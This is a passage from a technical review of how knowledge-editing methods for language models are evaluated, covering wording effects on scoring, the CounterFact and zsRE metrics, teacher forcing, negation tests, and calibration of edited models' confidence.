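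Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether rescoring removes the effect of wording, in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained English and Spanish models with 1 to 8 billion weights on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models. Models of the same size should then know the same things in either language, so a large gap between their scores would suggest a problem with the test. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart with raw probabilities. The gap widened to 5.9 points after dividing by the number of characters and to 8.0 after dividing by the number of tokens. PMI narrowed it only to 4.4 points and lowered both models' accuracy by about ten points.

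Part of that gap came from the prompts, which had English labels and no worked examples even for the Spanish model. After the researchers fixed the prompts, the gap was 2.3 points. They then had another AI model paraphrase every option, right or wrong, and scored each option by the most probable of up to six wordings. This reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Adding up the wordings' probabilities worked almost as well, leaving a gap of 0.6 points. Averaging their log-probabilities left a gap of 4.8 points, because one awkward paraphrase can lower the average a lot.

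In one comparison on ARC-Easy, counting more wordings changed the smallest English model's answer from wrong to right on 102 questions and from right to wrong on 149. On a question about how to identify a mineral, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", lost with a log-probability of −28.9, but its paraphrase "Streak test" won with −10.6. On another question, the model had chosen the correct "They slow down" over "They speed up", but it narrowly preferred the wrong option when the two were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases". Its earlier success may therefore have depended more on the wording than on knowledge.

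Including paraphrases of only the correct answer greatly inflates measured accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it raised the accuracy of the English model with 8 billion weights from 54.4% to 68.2%, while including paraphrases of every option raised it only to 56.7%. Similarly, a researcher testing an edit biases the comparison towards success by looking up " Roma" and " the Eternal City" as well as " Rome", but only " Paris" for the original answer.

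Wording also matters in larger models. Janeiro and colleagues tested four models with 70 to 120 billion weights and found that paraphrasing only the correct answers raised scores by 5 to 9 points. When every option had paraphrases, the gap between English and Spanish scores narrowed by 14% to 32%. The models were not trained on matching documents in the two languages, so some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in knowledge.

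Other recent tests give little reason to expect rescoring to help by default. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied PMI and length normalisation to a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about pictures. Both methods helped when the correct option was shorter than the others and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, dividing by length unexpectedly lowered most models' accuracy on some tasks.

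The choice of scoring rule can also matter as much as the thing under study. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) compared three scoring rules and reports that they agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The researchers used PMI for the main results because they had chosen it in advance, not because it gave the best scores. Choosing the rule in advance also makes sense when evaluating edits, where it would be easy to try several rules and report the one that makes the edit look successful.

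### What a rescored number measures

A rescored number may help to rank answers, but it is no longer the probability that the model will write a given answer. In the table for the Eiffel Tower, the three ratios add up to 34.25, and probabilities can't add up to more than one. The phrase " seven hills" has the highest ratio, yet it would appear in only about three of every 10,000 sampled replies. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that turning such ratios into probabilities would require dividing by their sum over all possible strings, which would take far too much computation. The results would also be unreliable, because models' probabilities for very rare strings are often inaccurate. Even an exact calculation would describe a different way of generating text from the one the model uses.

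Length-normalised values are easier to mistake for probabilities because they lie between zero and one. For an answer of n tokens, *LUMOS* (2026) takes the nth root of the product of the token probabilities, which is their geometric mean, and reports it as a "normalized probability". If a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.03, its normalised value is 0.70. A one-token answer with the same probability has a normalised value of 0.03, although the model is just as likely to write either answer.

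Rescoring also doesn't help when a researcher compares one string before and after an edit, as long as the correction stays fixed. Suppose the probability of " Rome" rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If we divide both probabilities by the same baseline, the second is still three times the first. If we divide both log-probabilities by the same length, the size of the change may differ, but it is still an increase.

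The result can differ if we recalculate the baseline with the edited model. Suppose the edit raises the probability of " Rome" from 0.005 to 0.03 after "in the city of" alone, and from 0.01 to 0.03 after the full prompt. The ratio then falls from 0.01 / 0.005 = 2 to 0.03 / 0.03 = 1. This fall could be useful evidence that the edit has made " Rome" more probable in general but done little to link it to the Eiffel Tower. However, the ratio is a misleading estimate of how often users will read "Rome", because it falls while that frequency rises.

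## What do the standard tests of edited facts count as success?

Most tests of edited facts compare the probabilities of two strings, count how many tokens of an answer the model gets right, or look for an exact string in the text it writes. Each measure treats wording differently, so the same edited model can score above 80% on one test and almost zero on another.

### Is the target answer ahead of the original?

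Along with ROME, Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. A model is unlikely to have learned these facts in training, so if it gives one after an edit, the edit is probably the reason. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edit then receives three scores:

- The efficacy score uses the prompt from the edit, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". It is the share of edits after which the target answer is more probable than the original answer.
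- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score uses other subjects for which the original answer is true, as in "The native language of Montesquieu is". Here the original answer has to stay more probable than the target.

Each score also has a magnitude version, the average difference between the two probabilities. The table gives both versions for the unedited GPT-2 XL, but only the magnitudes after ROME edits. Leads are in percentage points.

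| Test | Unedited: tests passed | Unedited: average lead | After ROME: average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 22.2% | −4.8 | 97.9 |
| Paraphrase | 24.7% | −5.0 | 62.7 |
| Neighbourhood | 78.1% | 5.0 | 4 |

The last figure comes from a rerun in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023), in which the edited model passed 76% of the neighbourhood tests. Since a lead can't exceed 100 points, an average lead of 97.9 means ROME passed at least 97.9% of the efficacy tests. It also means the target string had an average probability of at least 0.979, so other wordings hardly matter on these prompts.

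They matter much more when the probabilities are small. A model passes the comparison with 0.03 against 0.02, or 0.0003 against 0.0002, and fails with 0.40 against 0.41. So model (a) can fail even though it mostly names Rome, while model (b), which rarely names either city, passes if " Paris" has a probability of 0.02. The magnitude version would at least show that model (b) passed by only one percentage point.

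Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, preferred the right answer on 83% of the neighbourhood prompts, but with an average lead of only 0.07. A modest shift in the model's wording could therefore change many of these results without changing any fact.

Meng and colleagues also had the edited models write text. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", which fits the new fact without using the word "medicine". Meng and colleagues scored such texts automatically by comparing their words with those in reference texts about people who really have the target property. Related vocabulary raises the score, but a text can contain it and still get the fact wrong.

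### Answers of several tokens

If the two answers differ in length, the comparison depends on how the researcher combines the probabilities of their tokens. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual test averages the negative log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and counts the edit as successful if the target has the lower average.

In an invented example about where somebody works, the target is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99. The original answer is "Harvard", a single token with a probability of 0.20.

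| Answer | Probability of the string | Average negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 0.0088 | 1.18 |
| Harvard | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The edit passes because 1.18 is lower than 1.61, even though the model is over 20 times as likely to write "Harvard" as the full target. The target's last three tokens are easy to predict, so they bring down its average despite the improbable first token.

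*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison in two ways, once as an average per token and once as the product of all the token probabilities. The two rules always agree if both answers have the same number of tokens, but can disagree if the lengths differ, as they do here. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper or its code shows which rule produced it.

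Another common test set, zsRE, consists of questions and gives no original answer to compare with the target. Researchers usually score it by token accuracy under teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

A = (1/n) × Σ 1[yₜ is the most probable token after x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁]

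where 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. In the example above, the model misses "Massachusetts" and then gets "Institute", "of" and "Technology" right, for a score of 75%. It would probably have predicted those three tokens after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters in an unedited chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They took 2,000 prompts from each of the two test sets, all about facts that an edit should leave alone, and used another model to check whether Llama's replies matched the dataset's answers. The replies matched on 33% of the zsRE prompts and 51% of the CounterFact prompts. The table shows the percentage scores on each group.

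| Test | Reply agrees with the dataset | Reply disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, exact match | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| zsRE, token accuracy | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| CounterFact, comparison of two answers | 97.6 | 81.2 |

Token accuracy barely separates the facts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The comparison does somewhat better, but the model still passes it on 81.2% of the prompts it answers wrongly, because a wrong answer can easily be more probable than a second wrong answer. Exact match accepts no wrong replies, but it rejects almost two thirds of the right ones on CounterFact and nearly all on zsRE. For example, it rejects "MIT" when the expected answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

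These conventions are still in use. Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed new tests for unrelated facts, but when they compared ten editing methods, they scored the edits themselves in the usual way. On zsRE, the unedited Llama model already had an efficacy of 38.1%. WISE, one of the ten methods, raised this by only 2.5 points, to 40.6%, so a zsRE score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

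### Side effects that a comparison misses

The neighbourhood score is meant to detect when an edit changes facts it should leave alone. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues argued in 2023 that the score missed many such changes, partly because its prompts never mention the edited subject. After a ROME edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, a small version of GPT-2 completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text had mentioned the Louvre earlier.

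They therefore made a harder version, CounterFact+, which states the edited fact before each neighbourhood prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the neighbourhood scores for GPT-2 XL edited with ROME and two other methods. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and FT-L retrains one layer with a limit on how far its weights can move.

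| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 |

ROME's score falls by 0.62, but the edit doesn't explain the whole drop. The unedited model's score also falls, by 0.26, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The gap between ROME and the unedited model on CounterFact+, 0.38, better measures the damage. After ROME edits, the target's probability on these prompts exceeded the right answer's by an average of 0.38. The target's average probability was therefore at least 0.38, so the result is not just a reversal between two tiny probabilities.

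The comparison also ignores every token except the two it compares. To include the others, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the unedited model's distribution over the next token and P* the edited model's, the formula is

KL = Σ P(w) × log[P(w) / P*(w)]

with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, they report 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on CounterFact and 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CounterFact+.

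These values can't be the sums in the formula. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the change in the difference between two tokens' probabilities to at most √(2 × KL). With a divergence of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, that difference could change by at most 0.008. But on CounterFact+, the right answer went from an average lead of 0.08 in the unedited model to an average deficit of 0.38 after the edits, a change of 0.46. A change that large requires an average divergence of at least 0.106 (0.46² / 2), over 3,000 times the reported value.

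The calculation most likely averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing over it. Multiplying these values by the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, gives about 0.08 for CounterFact and 1.7 for CounterFact+, which fits the bound. Comparisons between methods on the same model are unaffected, because every value is too small by the same factor. However, anyone who compared these values with the divergences in other papers would conclude that the edits had almost no side effects.

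Liu and colleagues (2026) report much larger divergences. After they made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, the divergence on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts was 0.43. The neighbourhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most probable next token changed on 23% of the prompts. With another method, RLEdit, on zsRE, token accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, but the most probable next token changed on over 98% of them.

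Measures based on the whole distribution are more sensitive, but they don't show whether the fact or only the wording has changed. If an edited model starts its reply with " The" instead of " Paris", the most probable token has changed and the divergence may be large, even if the full reply still names Paris. A large divergence is therefore a reason to read the model's answers before concluding that the edit has damaged them.

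### What does the edited model write?

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested the editing method of that name and many others on CounterFact facts that the unedited models already got right. They report both the usual comparison and a stricter test that requires every token of the answer to be the most probable one given the correct tokens before it.

That test also uses teacher forcing, but here it doesn't distort the result. If the first token of the answer is the most probable, greedy decoding picks it. The second prediction then starts from the same text as under teacher forcing, and so on to the end of the answer. A model therefore passes exactly when greedy decoding would begin its output with the answer. Teacher forcing inflates token accuracy only because that score counts correct predictions that follow a wrong one.

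The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights after 1,000 edits. The first two columns of numbers cover the edited facts and the last two cover neighbouring facts.

| Method | Target more probable than original | Target written exactly | Original more probable than target | Original written exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 52.7 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| NSE | 83.7 | 1.4 | 98.0 | 62.2 |
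| MEMIT | 90.8 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT | 100.0 | 99.7 | 84.4 | 74.2 |

MEND scores about 50% on the comparisons, which is what we'd expect by chance. After these edits, the model scored zero on a set of general language tests, so it was almost certainly broken. A broken model still passes about half of the comparisons, since one of any two strings has to be more probable. So 50% is a more sensible baseline for this kind of score than 0%.

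The results for NSE are more puzzling. The edited model kept nearly all of its ability on the general tests and preferred the target to the original on 83.7% of the prompts, but it wrote the target on only 1.4%. So in most cases it must have written neither string. It could have written the target in other words, a phrase that gives no answer, or a third answer, but we can't tell which from the two scores.

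For AlphaEdit, the gap is mainly in the neighbouring facts. The original answer was still more probable than the target on 72.7% of the prompts, but the model wrote it on only 31.0%. The gap can be much wider after more edits. After 5,000 edits with SUIT, the figures were 83.2% and 19.5%. Some of the missing answers may be harmless rewordings, but the model had written the exact answer on every one of these prompts before the edits, so the edits changed what it wrote on about four in five.

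On zsRE, exact match is almost useless as a test of what the model knows, because the prompts are questions and chat models often reply in full sentences. Park and colleagues give the example of a question about an airline's airport, where the dataset's answer is a bare name but the model may begin with "China United Airlines is part of". If they had kept only the records where the unedited Llama model gave exact answers, including on the neighbouring questions, 144 of 19,086 would have remained. To measure side effects, they instead checked whether the first one to four tokens of the model's reply stayed the same after the edit. This avoids penalising a model for not using the dataset's wording, but it still counts any change of wording in those tokens as damage.

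A judge that reads the whole reply can accept other wordings. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the judge in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They edited a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to correct its wrong answers to ordinary quiz and search questions. Averaged over six methods, the edited models then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% in the usual tests of edits.

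Teacher forcing may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of test differ in four ways. Besides removing teacher forcing, Yang and colleagues put instructions before the question, let the model end its own answer, and replaced token accuracy with the judge. They also changed these conditions separately, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the prompt is always the bare question. FT-M retrains part of the model, and WISE stores new facts in an added memory.

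| Test | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, token accuracy | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Free generation, cut to the target's length | 96.7% | 100.0% | 76.5% |
| The judge replaces token accuracy | 95.4% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| The model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 20.2% | 4.6% |

For ROME, removing teacher forcing lowered the score by less than two points, while letting the model continue until it stopped lowered it by almost 48 points. Teacher forcing mattered more for WISE, and for ROME when the prompt included instructions. With instructions, removing it lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%.

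The stopping rule has such a large effect because the edited models often keep writing after the answer. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another gave the expected "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". A user would be unhappy with either reply, but the first model failed to stop, not to learn the name. A researcher who wants to know whether the edit stored the fact should count failures to stop separately from failures to learn. Instructions in the prompt made it easier for the models to stop and raised FT-M's final score from 20.2% to 52.8%.

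Cutting the reply to the target's length hides these errors, but it can also hide a right answer that comes a few words later.

GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the model's original weights, scored 99.2% when the prompt was only the question and 0.3% when instructions came before it. In both tests, replies were cut to the target answer's length and scored by the same judge, so neither where the replies stopped nor how they were worded explains the drop. The edit seems to have worked on little more than the exact prompt used to make it.

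### Negation, true or false, and prompts without the subject

If an edit has really changed a fact, the model should be able to use the new fact in other kinds of sentence. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation. They edited models so that "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" leads to "English", then changed "is" to "is not", which makes "English" the wrong continuation.

The table shows Llama 3's results on three sets of facts after 2,000 edits with MEMIT. A high percentage is good after "is" and bad after "is not".

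| Test set | Wrote the target after "is" | Wrote it after "is not" | Target ahead of original after "is" | Target ahead after "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 94.6% | 80.3% |

On the first two test sets, the edited model usually gave the target answer whether or not the sentence was negated. On Wiki-Counterfact, the target was more probable than the original answer on 80.3% of the negated prompts, but the model wrote it on only 6.2%. Comparing the two probabilities therefore makes the model seem to ignore negation there as well, even though it rarely makes that mistake in the text it writes.

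The reverse test gave a similar result. After edits that taught the model "is not English", it completed the plain CounterFact sentence with the target answer 81.5% of the time.

These methods are likely to make such mistakes because they store the new answer under a key taken from the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edited weights therefore retrieve the same value in both sentences, and the "not" can affect only later steps in the network.

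Still, the size of the effect is uncertain because the study doesn't report how unedited models respond to the negated prompts. "Her mother tongue is not English" is a natural sentence about a French actress, so an unedited model might sometimes complete the prompt with "English" too. Running the negated prompts before the edit would show how many of the errors are new.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model to reply with only "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 answered "True" for 64.6% of the new facts, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did so for 37.3%. The same edits had scored 98.2% and 93.4% when the models had to write the target answer. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the gap, since the instructions allow only two replies and capitalization doesn't change their meaning.

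However, their counting method lowered these scores because it left out every statement that the model had labeled true both before and after the edit. Suppose that, out of 100 statements, the model labeled 30 true both times, changed its label from false to true on 40, and labeled the other 30 false both times. The edited model labels 70 of the 100 true, but the published method would leave out the first 30 and report 40 out of 70, or 57%. This is a reasonable way to measure how many labels the edits changed, but it understates how many of the new facts the edited model labels true.

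A prompt can also describe a subject without naming it. Jacques Thibodeau tested ROME edits with prompts of this kind and found that the new fact did not carry over to them. For example, we could ask where the iron tower is that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair. Without the words "Eiffel Tower", the model may never produce the key that retrieves the new value. If it answers "Paris", the edit has failed on that prompt, and also accepting " Roma" or "the Eternal City" would not change the result.

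## Are an edited model's probabilities calibrated?

An edited model can give the right answer with a misleading probability. The probability a model assigns to its answer is called its confidence, and a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives with a confidence of 0.80 are correct.

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

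| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |conf(b) − acc(b)|

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12. Without the absolute value, the same sum gives a signed error of 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.02. A negative signed error means that the model is underconfident, or right more often than its probabilities suggest. A positive one means that it is overconfident.

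The signed error makes this model look almost perfectly calibrated, because overconfidence in the first bin cancels underconfidence in the other two. Over all bins, it equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, here 0.67 − 0.69 = −0.02. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, a model with an accuracy of 0.69 must have a signed error between −0.69 and +0.31, and a model that is always right can't be overconfident.

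### Tokens, strings and answers can give different results

*Calibrated Interpretation* (2022), a study of models that turn sentences into computer programs, distinguishes calibration on single tokens from calibration over the whole sequence. Token scores can show where a model goes wrong, but calibration over the whole sequence matters more for safety because a computer runs the entire program.

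Calibration per token and calibration on full answers can differ a lot. In the earlier example, the model gives "Harvard" a probability of 0.20, higher than that of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but its token accuracy is still 0.75. Its average confidence per token is 0.77, so it would seem well calibrated on a test set of such answers, even though every full answer would be wrong, with a confidence of 0.20.

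Wording causes another difference. Suppose a model names the right city on 80 of 100 questions. On every question, its answer has a class probability of 0.80, which is the total for all wordings of that answer, and the wording it writes has a probability of 0.60.

| Confidence based on | Marking | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer class | Any correct wording | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
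| One string | Any correct wording | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| One string | Exact match, rejecting 20 correct answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model is the same in all three rows. It looks underconfident in the second because the probability of one string leaves out the other wordings. In the third, strict marking lowers the accuracy as well, so the problem doesn't show.

### Confidence after ROME, MEND and IKE

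The main study of calibration after edits is *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, by Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025). They tested five base models and a chat version of each, all with 3 to 8 billion weights. They edited the weights with ROME and with MEND, which trains small extra networks to work out the changes. They also tested IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

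The test sets had 837 records from WikiData-counterfact and 1,301 from zsRE. One record changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The researchers tested each model on the prompt used for the edit and on a paraphrase, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". They counted the old answer as correct before the edit and the new one as correct afterwards. For answers of several tokens, they multiplied the token probabilities, so they measured the calibration of whole strings.

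The table shows ROME's results on the paraphrased WikiData prompts. The average confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and signed error.

| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after | Signed error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.184, 0.529 | 0.152, 0.425 | −0.032, −0.104 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.250, 0.690 | 0.127, 0.547 | −0.123, −0.143 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.125, 0.673 | 0.094, 0.516 | −0.031, −0.157 |
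| Mistral-7B | 0.178, 0.379 | 0.163, 0.358 | −0.015, −0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000, 0.671 | 0.076, 0.528 | +0.076, −0.143 |

Confidence rose in all five models, but accuracy rose more, so the signed error fell. It also fell in the five chat versions. Some of the changes are small. For Llama3-8B, the signed error fell by only 0.020, and each of the two values has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the change could be due to chance. The fall of 0.126 for Llama3.2-3B is far too large to be due to chance.

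The results for Qwen2.5-7B before the edit are suspicious. Both it and its chat version scored 0.000 on both test sets, while the other models scored between 12.5% and 32.4% on WikiData. It is hard to believe that a model of this size had learned none of the answers, especially as it gave the new answer on 98.8% of the original prompts after ROME edits. A mismatch with the expected output format, such as a space, seems more likely, although this is an inference. A model with zero accuracy can't be underconfident, so the change from +0.076 to −0.143 is weak evidence of the edit's effect. Its ECE before the edit was also 0.076, better than Llama3-8B's 0.127, because a model that is always wrong only needs low confidence to get a low ECE.

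At least two of the published signed errors must be misprints. One implies an average confidence of 1.038, above the maximum of 1, and the other has a larger absolute value than the ECE for the same test, which is impossible.

### Where the pattern breaks

On the original prompts, underconfidence often shrank. ROME brought the signed error of Llama3-8B from −0.137 to −0.045 and that of Llama2-7B from −0.141 to −0.018. Mistral-7B went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

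Before editing, the chat models were usually more confident than their base versions. After ROME edits, all five chat models had signed errors closer to zero on the paraphrased WikiData prompts than their base versions did. For Llama2-7B-chat, the edit reduced the signed error from +0.104 to +0.030. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing and training on human preferences push confidence in opposite directions and can partly cancel out.

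After editing with MEND, every model's accuracy on the paraphrased WikiData prompts was below 0.48, and eight of the ten models were overconfident. On the paraphrased zsRE prompts, accuracy was between 0.40 and 0.84, and eight of the ten were underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude from the WikiData results that only successful edits cause underconfidence.

This link may simply reflect the limits on the signed error, which leave more room for underconfidence and less for overconfidence as accuracy rises. When the accuracy of Llama3.2-3B rose from 0.125 to 0.673, the possible range of its signed error moved from [−0.125, +0.875] to [−0.673, +0.327]. The errors before and after an edit are also measured on different answers, the first on old facts that the model may not know and the second on new facts that the edit has just taught it.

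Underconfidence can matter in practice. Hasegawa and colleagues describe a help system that sends an answer to the user only if its probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. If the model were underconfident, staff would have to handle many questions that it had answered correctly.

### Could divided wordings explain the underconfidence?

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds as soon as the target is clearly more probable than every other token, so editing methods don't need to raise its probability further. This explanation fits the results on the original prompts fairly well. ROME's optimiser continues after the target becomes the most probable token, but in the settings used by Meng and colleagues it can stop once the target's probability reaches about 95%. After the edits to Llama3-8B, the average confidence on the original prompts was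 0.941.

The explanation works less well for paraphrases, which aren't used in the optimisation. It also doesn't fit IKE, which has no optimiser to stop early. With IKE, Llama3.2-3B had a signed error of −0.158 on the paraphrased WikiData prompts.

Another possible cause is surface form competition, where different wordings of the same answer split its probability. In Llama3-8B after ROME, the average confidence was 0.547 and the accuracy was 0.690. If the total probability of all wordings of the answer also averaged 0.690, the measured wording would need to hold about 79% of that total to explain the gap. A share of that size is quite possible for country names and job titles.

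However, competition between wordings can explain why underconfidence grew only if that competition increased after the edit, and there are reasons to expect that it decreased. ROME optimises one exact string, and IKE puts that string in the prompt, where the model can copy it. In the DiCaprio example, the old answer, "United States of America", also has more common wordings than "Syria". Competition between wordings may therefore contribute to the underconfidence without being the main cause of its growth.

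Continuations that don't answer the question could also lower the correct answer's probability without making the model wrong. After "country of citizenship is known as", a model may give some probability to a description or a nickname and still choose "Syria" under greedy decoding. Unedited models can also show this gap between probability and accuracy. GPT-2 XL gave known facts an average probability of 27.0%, but Meng and colleagues had included only facts that it got right, so its accuracy was 100% and its signed error was −0.73.

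Hasegawa and colleagues did not add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer, so their results can't separate these causes. If the summed probabilities matched the accuracy, wording would be enough to explain the underconfidence. If they were still too low, the missing probability would have to be on other answers or on continuations that don't answer the question.

### Calibration over meanings

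In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured the calibration of answer classes in unedited models. They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

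Across more than 650 experiments on general knowledge and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a few words or a full sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. An answer can therefore be split among many wordings without losing calibration, as long as the researcher counts those wordings together.

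Ordinary training can produce this calibration without aiming for it. Suppose a model has a confidence of c on a group of questions and is right on a fraction a of them. We multiply the probability of every string in its favourite answer class by eᵗ and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. If y is the correct text, the training loss on a question becomes

−log p(y) − t × 1[y is in the favourite class] + log(1 − c + c × eᵗ)

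At t = 0, the average slope of this loss is c − a, so unless c equals a, the model could lower its loss by making its favourite answers slightly more or less probable. If it is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, the best factor is about 0.64, which lowers its confidence to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on text should already have made improvements this simple.

This requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is easier for the capital of France than for a long calculation. Consistent with this, base models became badly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first. They were underconfident on school problems, where the most common answer was nearly always right but its share of the replies was often much lower than its accuracy.

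Post-training can also make a model poorly calibrated, and many chat models were overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not test edited models, but their explanation gives little reason to expect calibration after an edit. ROME's main objective, for example, does not reward a probability of 0.70 on paraphrases that the model gets right 70% of the time.

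Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings does not guarantee calibration either. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues gave models prompts that determine the right probabilities. In one, somebody draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The researchers added up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", with and without a leading space, and did the same for "blue". GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct figure is just over 50%.

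In eight open models, the base versions gave the two listed colours a total probability of 30% to 54%, while the chat versions gave them 54% to 100%. But the chat models generally divided this probability badly. Some favoured the colour that came first in the prompt and others the second, whatever the numbers were. Differences in capitals and spaces can't explain these errors, because the totals already included those variants.

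Dixon also holds that the class probability needs checking. In the medical example, the model had a total probability of 0.60 of writing one of the phrases for an urgent case. After a correction based on cases with known probabilities, the estimated chance that the patient's case really is urgent might be 0.51.

### Questions with several good answers

Most edits have one target answer, so the ideal probability for it is close to 1. That is a poor target if people reasonably give different answers. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoftEdit, which aims for a whole distribution instead, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for another. The distributions come from people's answers to questions about everyday life and about pictures, so calibration here means matching how often people give each answer.

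SoftEdit changes only the last-layer weights for tokens that occur in the target answers. One term in its loss matches the probabilities of the answers' first tokens to the target distribution. Another pushes the later tokens towards a probability of 1, so that the full answer is about as probable as its first token. This should work well if every answer begins with a different token, but it could not give New York 60% and New Jersey 40%, because both begin with " New".

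Further terms help the distribution carry over to similar questions, but not to those that need a different one. SoftEdit stores each change separately and applies it only to questions close enough to the edited one.

The main score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 for a perfect match. If the target is 60% for one answer and 40% for another, and the model gives the first answer 100%, the score is 0.51. The table shows results for a chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the questions about everyday life.

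| Method | Target | Match on edited question | Match on reworded question | Accuracy on edited question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning | one answer | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
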